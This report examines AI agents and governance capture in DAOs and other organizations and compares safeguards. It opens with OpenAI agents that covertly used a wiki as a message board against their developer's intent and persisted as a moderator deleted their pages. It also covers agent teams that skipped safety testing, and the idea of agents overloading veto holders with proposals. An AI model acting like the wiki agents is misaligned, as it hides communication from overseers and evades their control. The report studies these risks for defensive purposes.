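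Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that the agents could write pages faster than volunteers could remove them. A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June. By the middle of the month there were thousands of edits a week, and the moderator spent evenings deleting pages for about six weeks. Some agents tried to keep the exchange going after the deletions began.

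Hardly anyone else knew about the incident until outside researchers found it in late August. The press reported it on 4 September, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards and said there should be more transparency about such incidents (Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026)). OpenAI classed the incident as misalignment, meaning an AI system's failure to follow human intentions, and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months.

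The incident may have been part of wider agent activity. Volunteers have found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most of these finds are a few posts. Many have not been independently confirmed, and most of the sites have not been linked to a particular company.

The DseWiki incident shows that large numbers of agents can act against their developer's intentions on a site that few people are watching, and can produce more work than its volunteers can handle. It is evidence only about the agents' conduct, because DseWiki held no vote and no agent gained a formal office there.

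The moderator noticed the problem but lacked the time to deal with it and couldn't switch the agents off. The agents' activity ended abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that OpenAI employees had stopped it. Still, the moderator always had the right to delete the agents' pages, while an organization's members can't delete validly cast votes.

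### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence without any agent breaking a rule or seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and so can't neglect people completely. If AI does more of the work, that dependence weakens, and people have less power to back up their votes.

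The researchers' example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxes. These governments need less from their citizens, so they tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. Politicians could rely on AI to recommend laws, write them and explain existing ones. Elections would continue, but their results would have less effect on what the government did.

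Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push this process along, because companies and countries that keep people in charge might fall behind those that don't. They also expect losses in one area to cause losses in another. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers could use the money to influence the laws on replacing workers.

The argument is mostly about whole societies, but parts of it apply to smaller organizations. A club that needs its members' fees and volunteer work has to keep them reasonably happy, and its treasurer can refuse to make a suspicious payment. Even without AI, a DAO with a large treasury and automatic payments may need neither its members' money nor their help. If absent members let agents vote for them, turnout could approach 100% even though nobody was following the decisions, and low turnout would no longer be there as the usual warning sign.

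*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like this one for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. If people can interrupt the process, the outcome is much less certain. Members of organizations sometimes do interrupt it. Arbitrum's members took back nearly all the votes that agents were directing, and Croydon's residents returned to restore their school budget.

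Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that people who resist may lose out to those who don't, and that the pressures on different parts of society reinforce one another. This answer is stronger for companies and countries than for voluntary organizations. A housing cooperative will not go out of business because its members insist on reading the accounts themselves. But members can reclaim their authority only if they notice that they are losing it and still have enough votes. There is no recorded case of gradual disempowerment, and no experiment has tested the argument.

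### What limited earlier attempts

Earlier attempts at capture depended on attention, money, eligible votes, identity and control over how decisions took effect. AI would probably change the role of attention most.

AI makes it much easier to read proposals and monitor votes. This helps attackers, but it also helps defenders, who have usually been the ones short of attention, as at Synthetify, where only the attacker was watching.

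AI doesn't make votes cheaper to buy, so an agent would have needed as much money as BonkDAO's attacker spent. But in a few of the 2026 takeovers, votes were so cheap that money was hardly an obstacle.

AI agents also don't increase the number of eligible votes. An agent can cast only the votes that its operator holds or that others have delegated to it, and tokens bought after the snapshot don't count. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* found that the ten largest token holders had more than half the voting power in 39 of the 48 DAOs it examined. An outsider could not outvote those ten if they all voted the same way. AI might make it easier to campaign for other people's votes, but that would help an honest challenger or the current leaders just as much.

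Identity checks matter where each person has one vote, and AI could weaken checks that rely only on plausible paperwork. It would have less effect on a rule that members must attend in person or own a home in the building. In most DAOs, identity was never much of a limit because voting power depends on how many tokens someone holds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that checking voters' identities conflicts with the privacy norms of blockchain communities, and that the available compromises are imperfect.

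Treasurers, solicitors and other people would still carry out an organization's decisions unless it chose to replace them. But if a DAO's software carries out votes automatically and nobody has a veto, an AI agent that won a vote would face no further human check.

### AI that works for absent members

AI could make it much easier for members to stay informed. A club member whose vote has an expected value of $2 won't spend an evening reading the accounts, but might let an agent do it for a few cents. *Slaying the Dragon* suggests that agents could watch for votes that affect a particular member, send an alert, or vote according to preferences the member has set, even during a holiday.

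An alert might have helped at Build Finance, where members missed the second takeover proposal. Alerts would be especially useful in organizations where a proposal passes unless enough members object. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* warns that contentious proposals may receive too little scrutiny under such a rule, because silence counts as consent. An alert wouldn't have helped at Beanstalk, where the attacker could outvote everyone else.

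Agents might also detect a mismatch between a proposal's description and its code, like the one in BonkDAO's disguised proposal. The code is usually public, but few token holders can read it. An agent could explain in plain language that a proposal would transfer funds to an unknown address.

A single organization could probably tolerate an agent's false alarms. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is malicious, and an agent detects 95% of malicious proposals but also flags 2% of honest ones. It would raise about 20 false alarms for every real attack. But a DAO with 50 proposals a year would get only about one false alarm a year, which its members could easily check. Someone monitoring hundreds of similar DAOs would have to check hundreds a year.

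A bigger worry is that members would trust the agent too much. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* cites research in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct. *Slaying the Dragon* adds that malicious people could manipulate even an agent that shares its user's goals.

AI tools can also be involved in the mistakes that reviewers need to catch. Xia and colleagues describe a $1.78 million loss at Moonwell, a lending service, after the software that supplied outside data was misconfigured. A record of changes to that software listed an AI tool as co-author, although Moonwell's own report did not blame AI-written code.

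Most of these benefits have been argued for but not yet demonstrated. The arguments for them are at least as plausible as the arguments about attackers, because an agent that reads a proposal and sends a warning needs no money, votes or authority. But the members who would benefit most from such an agent are also the least likely to set one up.

### Would more AI voters check more?

Even if every member had an agent and thousands of agents read each proposal, they might all miss a serious problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents often checked their work less than a single agent did, although it studied agents doing a job together, not voters.

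In one experiment, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, for an average of $1,445.

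The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same AI model, and ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models, and 5 points or less for the two least capable ones.

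Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the problem once they found it. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd may fail to help in an emergency. Averaged over all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

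Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to give the team a written safety specification and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it.

The results were less clear in another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Most models showed a gap of 12 to 17 points, but Mythos Preview had the smallest, at 3 points. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap. So we can't safely assume that better models will make the problem larger or smaller. All five models came from Anthropic, and other companies' models may behave differently.

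Each programmer in these teams was responsible for one part of the program, and staying within that part was often a sensible way to follow instructions. A member's voting agent, however, would normally receive the whole proposal, which makes it more like the single agent that checked. Agents that vote separately also can't assume that a colleague has done the testing, unless they know how the others work.

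The problem could return if agents rely on one another. Event Horizon's agents read the forum discussion before voting, and other agents might write most of that discussion in the future. An agent that found no objections there might assume the proposal was safe, although none of the others had examined the code. Even if they all examined it, agents using the same model might overlook the same flaw. An organization with 150 voting agents could then get less scrutiny than one that made a single agent responsible for checking every proposal.

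## Which safeguards have worked?

A safeguard can prevent a hostile vote from succeeding, delay its effects, alert people who could stop it, or help recover what the organization lost. BonkDAO had very little protection of any of these kinds when a token buyer passed a proposal that emptied its treasury in July 2026. Some members voted against the proposal, but Hypernative counts only about 710 million tokens on their side, compared with the attacker's 882 billion.

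Few safeguards have faced enough real attacks for a firm verdict, and the evidence for some of them is mostly argument.

| Safeguard | What it does | Best evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto holder or human signers | Prevents an approved proposal from taking effect | Present in all five failed attacks reviewed by Pahari and colleagues | A few people can overrule the members |
| Timelock | Delays the effects of a vote | Useful mainly when someone can cancel | Slows urgent repairs |
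| Extended voting | Delays the result after a late surge | Would probably have changed Compound's 2024 vote | Slower decisions |
| Spending limit | Reduces the loss from one bad vote | Mostly theoretical | Large honest payments need several votes |
| Monitoring | Detects suspicious proposals | Two defeated proposals, both described by the firms involved | False alarms, and someone must respond |
| Court review | Prevents or reverses an unfair decision | Restored a meeting date in *Schnell* | Slow, and needs a known defendant |
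| Identity checks | Prevent one person from posing as many | Seemed to deter bots at Idena, but not paid participants | Less privacy |
| Freezing stolen money | Helps recovery | Returned part of the Neutron money | Bystanders lose access too |

### Ten attacks, and a veto that nobody used

The best evidence about vetoes comes from ten attacks in the 2024 catalogue in which someone acquired tokens to win a vote. Pahari and colleagues found that five failed. In each of those five, a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify that it had passed and could go ahead.

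That doesn't prove the veto stopped all five. A veto holder may never need to act if members outvote the attacker or the attacker gives up first.

One of the five successful attacks hit Yuan Finance, where a veto holder had the power to cancel the proposal but did not. The study doesn't explain why. A veto works only if its holder hears about the proposal, recognizes the danger and acts in time. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, the veto works about 73% of the time. The researchers conclude that veto holders have to keep track of every open proposal, which is work that ordinary members avoid.

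The study implies that the other four successful attacks hit DAOs with no such protection. If so, where somebody could step in, five of six attacks failed, and the other four attacks all succeeded. If vetoes made no difference, a split this favorable to them would occur by chance about once in 42 tries.

But the ten cases are the ones that attracted enough attention to be catalogued, so they are not a random sample. A veto may also discourage attacks that nobody hears about, and DAOs that appoint a veto holder may be better run in other ways. Even a random sample of ten would be too small, since five failures are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

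The researchers separately checked the rules of 48 DAOs. Nine had no timelock, and in 15 nobody could veto a harmful proposal or refuse to certify it. Seven had all three weaknesses that decided Compound's vote in July 2024: newly bought tokens carried votes immediately, nothing prevented a last-minute surge, and nobody could cancel the result.

In 38 of the 48 DAOs, somebody could cancel a proposal after its submission. In some of them, however, only the proposer has that power, and an attacker has no reason to use it. The researchers chose the 48 in May 2024 from active DAOs with large treasuries, so small and dormant DAOs could easily have weaker protection. Some of the 48 have since changed their rules. Compound, for example, appointed a veto holder.

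### Why a timelock needs someone who can cancel

A timelock gives people time to inspect an approved proposal. But Madhwal and colleagues point out that a harmful proposal will still take effect at the end of the delay unless someone can cancel or pause it. For example, if a hostile buyer wins a vote on Monday and nobody can cancel or pause the proposal, a two-day timelock only delays it until Wednesday.

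Customers of a lending service, for example, can use those two days to withdraw their deposits before a DAO changes the rules, but the DAO's treasury can't be protected this way. Feichtinger and colleagues note that a longer delay can also make an attack riskier if the attacker has to keep holding tokens whose price may fall.

Without a timelock, a proposal takes effect as soon as it passes, so a veto holder must cancel it before the vote ends, perhaps without knowing whether it would have passed.

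At Aave, people have canceled nine approved proposals before they took effect. Not all nine were necessarily attacks, because proposers may change their minds when market conditions change.

ENS, a DAO that runs a naming system for blockchain addresses, has both safeguards. In March 2024 a team called blockful found a weakness that could have led to a theft of about $150 million, according to netto.eth, in *Governance Security Bounty*. That figure may be too high, because it comes from a request to pay blockful for the discovery and netto.eth founded the firm. ENS responded by creating an eight-person Security Council, and any four members could cancel an approved proposal during its two-day timelock. According to ENS (2026), the council cannot use this power to submit or edit proposals or to move money from the treasury.

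### When the veto holder becomes the danger

Feichtinger and colleagues warn that a group that can cancel any decision may end up choosing which decisions members can make, and that a badly designed veto could give its holder access to the treasury. Madhwal and colleagues describe emergency bodies as a second center of power, which needs its own limits and supervision.

ENS had this argument in the summer of 2026. On 19 June an executive at ENS Labs, the company that develops the software, suggested moving control of the DAO's treasury to the board of a foundation. Nick Johnson, a co-founder of ENS, then assigned himself the votes attached to his tokens to support the plan. Those votes made up about half of all delegated votes, according to The Defiant's *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After Founder Blocks Security Council Renewal*.

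One council member, Brantly Millegan, called the plan "the equivalent of treasury capture by ENS Labs" and said he would prepare a veto. Critics thought Johnson was taking over the DAO with his votes. But the veto would have let four council members overrule a majority on a question of policy, even though Johnson owned the tokens and nobody had accused him of borrowing or hiding them.

The council's own authority was about to expire, because ENS members had given it only two years when they created it in 2024. They wanted to avoid "perpetuating centralized power," as alextnetto.eth wrote in *Security Council*. A proposal to renew it passed an informal poll but failed the binding vote, 1.14 million votes to 3.86 million (Tally's *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* (2026)). The Defiant estimates that Johnson held 3.26 million votes. Without them, the renewal would have passed by about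 1.14 million to 0.60 million. Johnson said that he supported the council but not its current members.

The expiry date was meant to limit the council, but it also gave the largest voter a chance to decide who would sit on it. Members elected a new council in July, shortly before the old one's power ran out. Johnson wrote the proposal that put the new council in place and holds one of its eight seats. According to The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council Weeks After Founder Blocked*, critics say this leaves one person effectively steering the DAO. At least one other member is a prominent critic of the push to give ENS Labs and the foundation more power.

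The new council needs five signatures to cancel a proposal. This makes a wrongful veto harder, but it also makes a justified one easier to block, since only four members now have to refuse to sign, compared with five before. A written charter prohibits vetoes of proposals that are merely controversial but allows them for specified abuses, such as a vote won with a flash loan or a transfer of much of the treasury to an account that isn't accountable to the DAO. Members could still disagree about whether a particular foundation is accountable to the DAO.

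Emergency powers can also threaten a single user. In June 2022, members of Solend, a lending service, approved emergency powers to take over the account of one very large borrower. Knight and Nelson (2022) reported in *Solana DeFi platform votes to reverse 'emergency powers' to take over whale* that a second vote canceled the first a day later. The reversal gave the team time to find a less drastic solution.

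These cases support giving a council narrow powers rather than broad ones. A council that can only cancel proposals may paralyze an organization, much as absent legislators can, but it can't use that power to take the treasury or someone's account. An expiry date and a way to remove members also help, though both return power to the voters the council may have to overrule.

### Late votes, spending limits and human signers

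Angle, Origin and Frax extend a vote after a late surge, which lets members respond without giving anyone a veto. The extension starts only if the proposal reaches its quorum late. In most of the DAOs in the study, only votes in favor count toward the quorum, so a sudden majority will usually trigger the extension. If opposing votes counted too, opponents could accidentally prevent the extension by meeting the quorum early.

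A spending limit reduces the damage if a bad proposal passes. Feichtinger and colleagues suggest capping how much of the treasury a single proposal can spend. If the cap is 5% of the remaining treasury, an attacker who wins ten times in a row can still take about 40%, so the DAO also needs a limit on total spending over a month or a year. They also describe an older idea for an "escape hatch," which holds outgoing payments for a day and reverses any that break such a limit.

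A minority can sometimes leave with its share of the treasury before the majority spends it. A large group of NounsDAO members did this by moving to a new DAO with a proportional part of the funds. The process is usually too slow to stop a surprise attack. It also works badly when a DAO controls the settings of a lending service, because those settings can't be divided among members.

DAOs that rely on human signers to carry out vote results have to trust people they may know little about. At Wonderland DAO, the treasury manager turned out to be a convicted criminal who had hidden his identity. SuperRare, a DAO for digital art, elects its signers and checks their identities, so prosecutors would know whom to charge if one of them stole.

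Another method, optimistic certification, lets anyone who puts down a deposit report the result of a vote. If nobody challenges the report, it stands. If someone does, a panel decides who is right and the loser forfeits a deposit. This reduces the power of the signers, but the panel usually consists of another project's token holders, so the DAO has to trust them instead. It also confirms only that the report is correct, so it would not stop an attacker who really won the vote.

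### Noticing a proposal in time

The Reserve proposal that Hypernative describes was unusual in a way that software could recognize. It would have replaced two of the contracts behind a token called hyUSD with code that had no history, and nobody had discussed the change on the forum. The token had been dormant for more than a year. An automated alert reached ABC Labs, the main development team, as soon as the proposal appeared, and the team warned token holders in a chat group. The holders committed enough tokens against the proposal to outweigh the attacker, who withdrew within 24 hours.

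About $80,000 was at stake in the Reserve case, along with the tokens that people had committed to hyUSD. BonkDAO lost roughly 250 times as much, and its attacker had far more reason to keep going. The Reserve case is good evidence that people can respond quickly once they know about an attack, but it doesn't show that they would have outvoted someone willing to spend $4 million.

In August 2026, Binance intervened against a proposal that could have given whoever submitted it access to a DAO's treasury, according to Faridi. The DAO's low threshold for submitting proposals had let them introduce it. After its systems detected the proposal, Binance told the project's team to gather opposing votes and asked other exchanges that listed the token to suspend deposits temporarily, which would have made stolen tokens harder to sell if the proposal had passed. Members voted it down, and the treasury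 lost nothing.

This account comes from Binance, which hasn't named the project or the token, so outsiders can't easily check whether the proposal was malicious, whether it was likely to pass, or whether members would have defeated it anyway. Binance's security chief said that outside monitoring firms had missed the proposal, a claim that also promotes Binance. The story is plausible, but it shows only that an alert came before a rejection. The alert was useful only because voting was still open and enough members responded.

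### Getting the money back

Recovery has the poorest record. After the attack on BonkDAO, the trail led to crypto exchanges, and the South Korean exchange Upbit suspended BONK deposits and withdrawals (The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026)). A freeze like this can trap stolen tokens, but it also locks out customers uninvolved in the theft. The 24-hour halt of the Cosmos Hub had the same drawback on a larger scale.

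Members sometimes have to bargain with the person who took the money. In October 2022 a trader drained the treasury of Mango Markets, a trading service, by manipulating the price of its token. He then proposed to return most of the money if Mango's DAO covered the service's bad debt and gave up legal action against him. That proposal failed, but members later approved a different deal and got part of the money back. The US government charged him anyway. Because the loss came from price manipulation rather than a vote, the case shows only what a DAO can recover when the attacker comes forward.

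### Safeguards in companies and associations

Companies and associations have used versions of these safeguards for much longer, and they can usually turn to a court. Notice of a meeting, for example, gives challengers time to campaign. In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft*, the directors moved a shareholder meeting to an earlier date, which left their challengers about five fewer weeks to campaign. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in late November 1971, nine days before the new date, and restored the original date, giving the challengers back the time to try to persuade other shareholders.

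The court could do this because the meeting had not yet happened. In a DAO that carries out votes automatically, a judge would rarely act that early.

Disclosure rules help shareholders find out when somebody is gathering votes. Investors who pass 5% of a listed American company must report it publicly, and since 2024 those who want to influence the company have generally had to report within five business days. Compound's members had no such report and badly underestimated the group buying tokens. But disclosure works only if buyers comply or regulators act quickly. The SEC's case against Perry, for example, came far too late to help Mylan's shareholders.

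A quorum floor prevents an organization from setting its quorum too low. Delaware's floor of one-third would have kept BonkDAO's buyer from meeting the quorum with 1% of the tokens. It would also stop most ordinary business in a typical DAO, where turnout is far below one-third. Companies can meet that floor because their large investors usually vote.

Independent counting protects against forged or miscounted votes if the counter really is independent. Prosecutors said the conspirators in the Las Vegas takeovers hired supposedly independent lawyers to run some of the elections, then paid them to help rig the results.

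Some companies also have defenses against anyone who buys too many shares. The best known is the poison pill, which lets all the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if one investor reaches a limit such as 15% without the board's consent. Suppose a company has 100 shares and an investor buys 15 of them. If the other shareholders buy one new share for each of the 85 they hold, the total rises to 185 and the investor's stake falls to about 8%. Almost no investors trigger a pill deliberately, because the threat of dilution deters them.

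Airgas, an American supplier of industrial gases, used a poison pill to block a takeover by its rival Air Products, which offered $70 a share. Air Products won three seats on the Airgas board in 2010, but the new directors came to agree with their colleagues that the offer was too low. In February 2011 a Delaware judge let the board keep the pill, and Air Products dropped its bid. Airgas agreed in 2015 to sell itself to another company for $143 a share, though a rising stock market explains part of the difference. The shareholders never got to accept or refuse the $70 offer. Like a DAO's veto, a pill protects owners only if the people who control it use it for the owners' benefit and not to keep their own jobs.

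A DAO would struggle to adopt a poison pill, because one buyer can spread tokens over many addresses. Pahari and colleagues traced Compound's 2024 vote to 29 addresses. A limit on each holder does little unless the organization can identify the holders.

### Does it help to know that each voter is a person?

A DAO that could identify distinct people could give each of them one vote, so that buying tokens would no longer give anyone control. Optimism, a DAO that governs a network built on Ethereum, partly uses this approach. It has one house where votes depend on tokens and another where each recognized citizen has one vote.

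Compromises between the two systems also depend on identity checks. Under quadratic voting, a person's votes equal the square root of their tokens, so someone with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes instead of 10,000. But if the same person could pose as 100 people with 100 tokens each, they would have 10 votes under each name, or 1,000 in all.

Idena, a blockchain network, tried to check that each participant was a different person without asking for names. Account holders all went online at the same time and had two minutes to solve several puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software (Ford, 2026, *Democratic Voting in DAOs*). One person couldn't take many tests at once, so each account that passed should have belonged to a different person.

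Idena's puzzles appeared to work against bots. But between 2019 and 2022, pools that paid real people to take part on their behalf increasingly dominated the network. The pools' operators could run many accounts cheaply, and they knew more than the people they paid about how the system worked and what an account was worth. The check could establish that a person had solved the puzzles, but not who controlled that person's account.

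The same thing could happen in a members' association if someone paid people to join and vote as instructed. The membership list would show real names, so the takeover would look like healthy growth.

Ford, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, has worked on a possible remedy in which voters register in person and use a private booth to create one real voting credential and as many fake ones as they like. All of them appear to work, but only votes cast with the real one count. A voter can give a fake one to a bully or a vote buyer, who can't tell the difference, so buying votes becomes a poor investment. In a study of the system, 96% of participants understood what the fake credentials were for, and 53% said they would create one in real life.

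This protects people who want to vote freely but face pressure. It is less effective when voters don't care about the result and give away their real credentials because that is easier. In-person registration would also be difficult for a DAO whose members live around the world and have never met, though Ford suggests holding many small events at the same time.

### Which safeguards would still work against an AI agent?

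Many safeguards apply equally to people and AI agents, including snapshots, quorums, timelocks, spending limits and rules that extend a vote. Monitoring can also work without identifying the attacker. At Reserve, the warning came from unfamiliar code and the lack of any discussion.

Safeguards that rely on punishment are weaker. A court can order an agent's operator to return money, but only if somebody can find them. Disclosure rules and identity checks for signers have the same weakness. The checks are useful mainly because people fear prosecution.

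Personhood checks would make it harder for one agent to pose as thousands of members. But thousands of real members could still let agents vote for them, and a pool could still pay people to pass the check and then use software to cast their votes. Idena's puzzles predate today's AI models, so their apparent success against bots is weak evidence that similar puzzles would work now.

Veto holders could receive more proposals than they have time to read. Suppose an agent helped someone submit 50 proposals at once, and each took an hour to check. A council member would need 50 hours to read them all, but a two-day timelock lasts only 48. Members could divide the work, but each would then have to trust the others' reading before signing. Feichtinger and colleagues recommend limiting how many proposals one person can have open at a time. Requiring many tokens for each proposal also helps, because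 an agent can write proposals much more easily than it can buy tokens.

Only Arbitrum seems to have tried any of these safeguards on AI voters, and the agents there were not attackers. Signers could veto the pool's votes, but the limit on the agents came from members, who took back most of the tokens the DAO had lent.

An AI agent could not openly join ENS's council because members must pass identity and background checks and sign a legal agreement. A member could still ask an agent which proposals to cancel and always follow its advice. The DAO can remove a member who knowingly acts outside the council's mandate, so the member would be accountable for the agent's mistakes.
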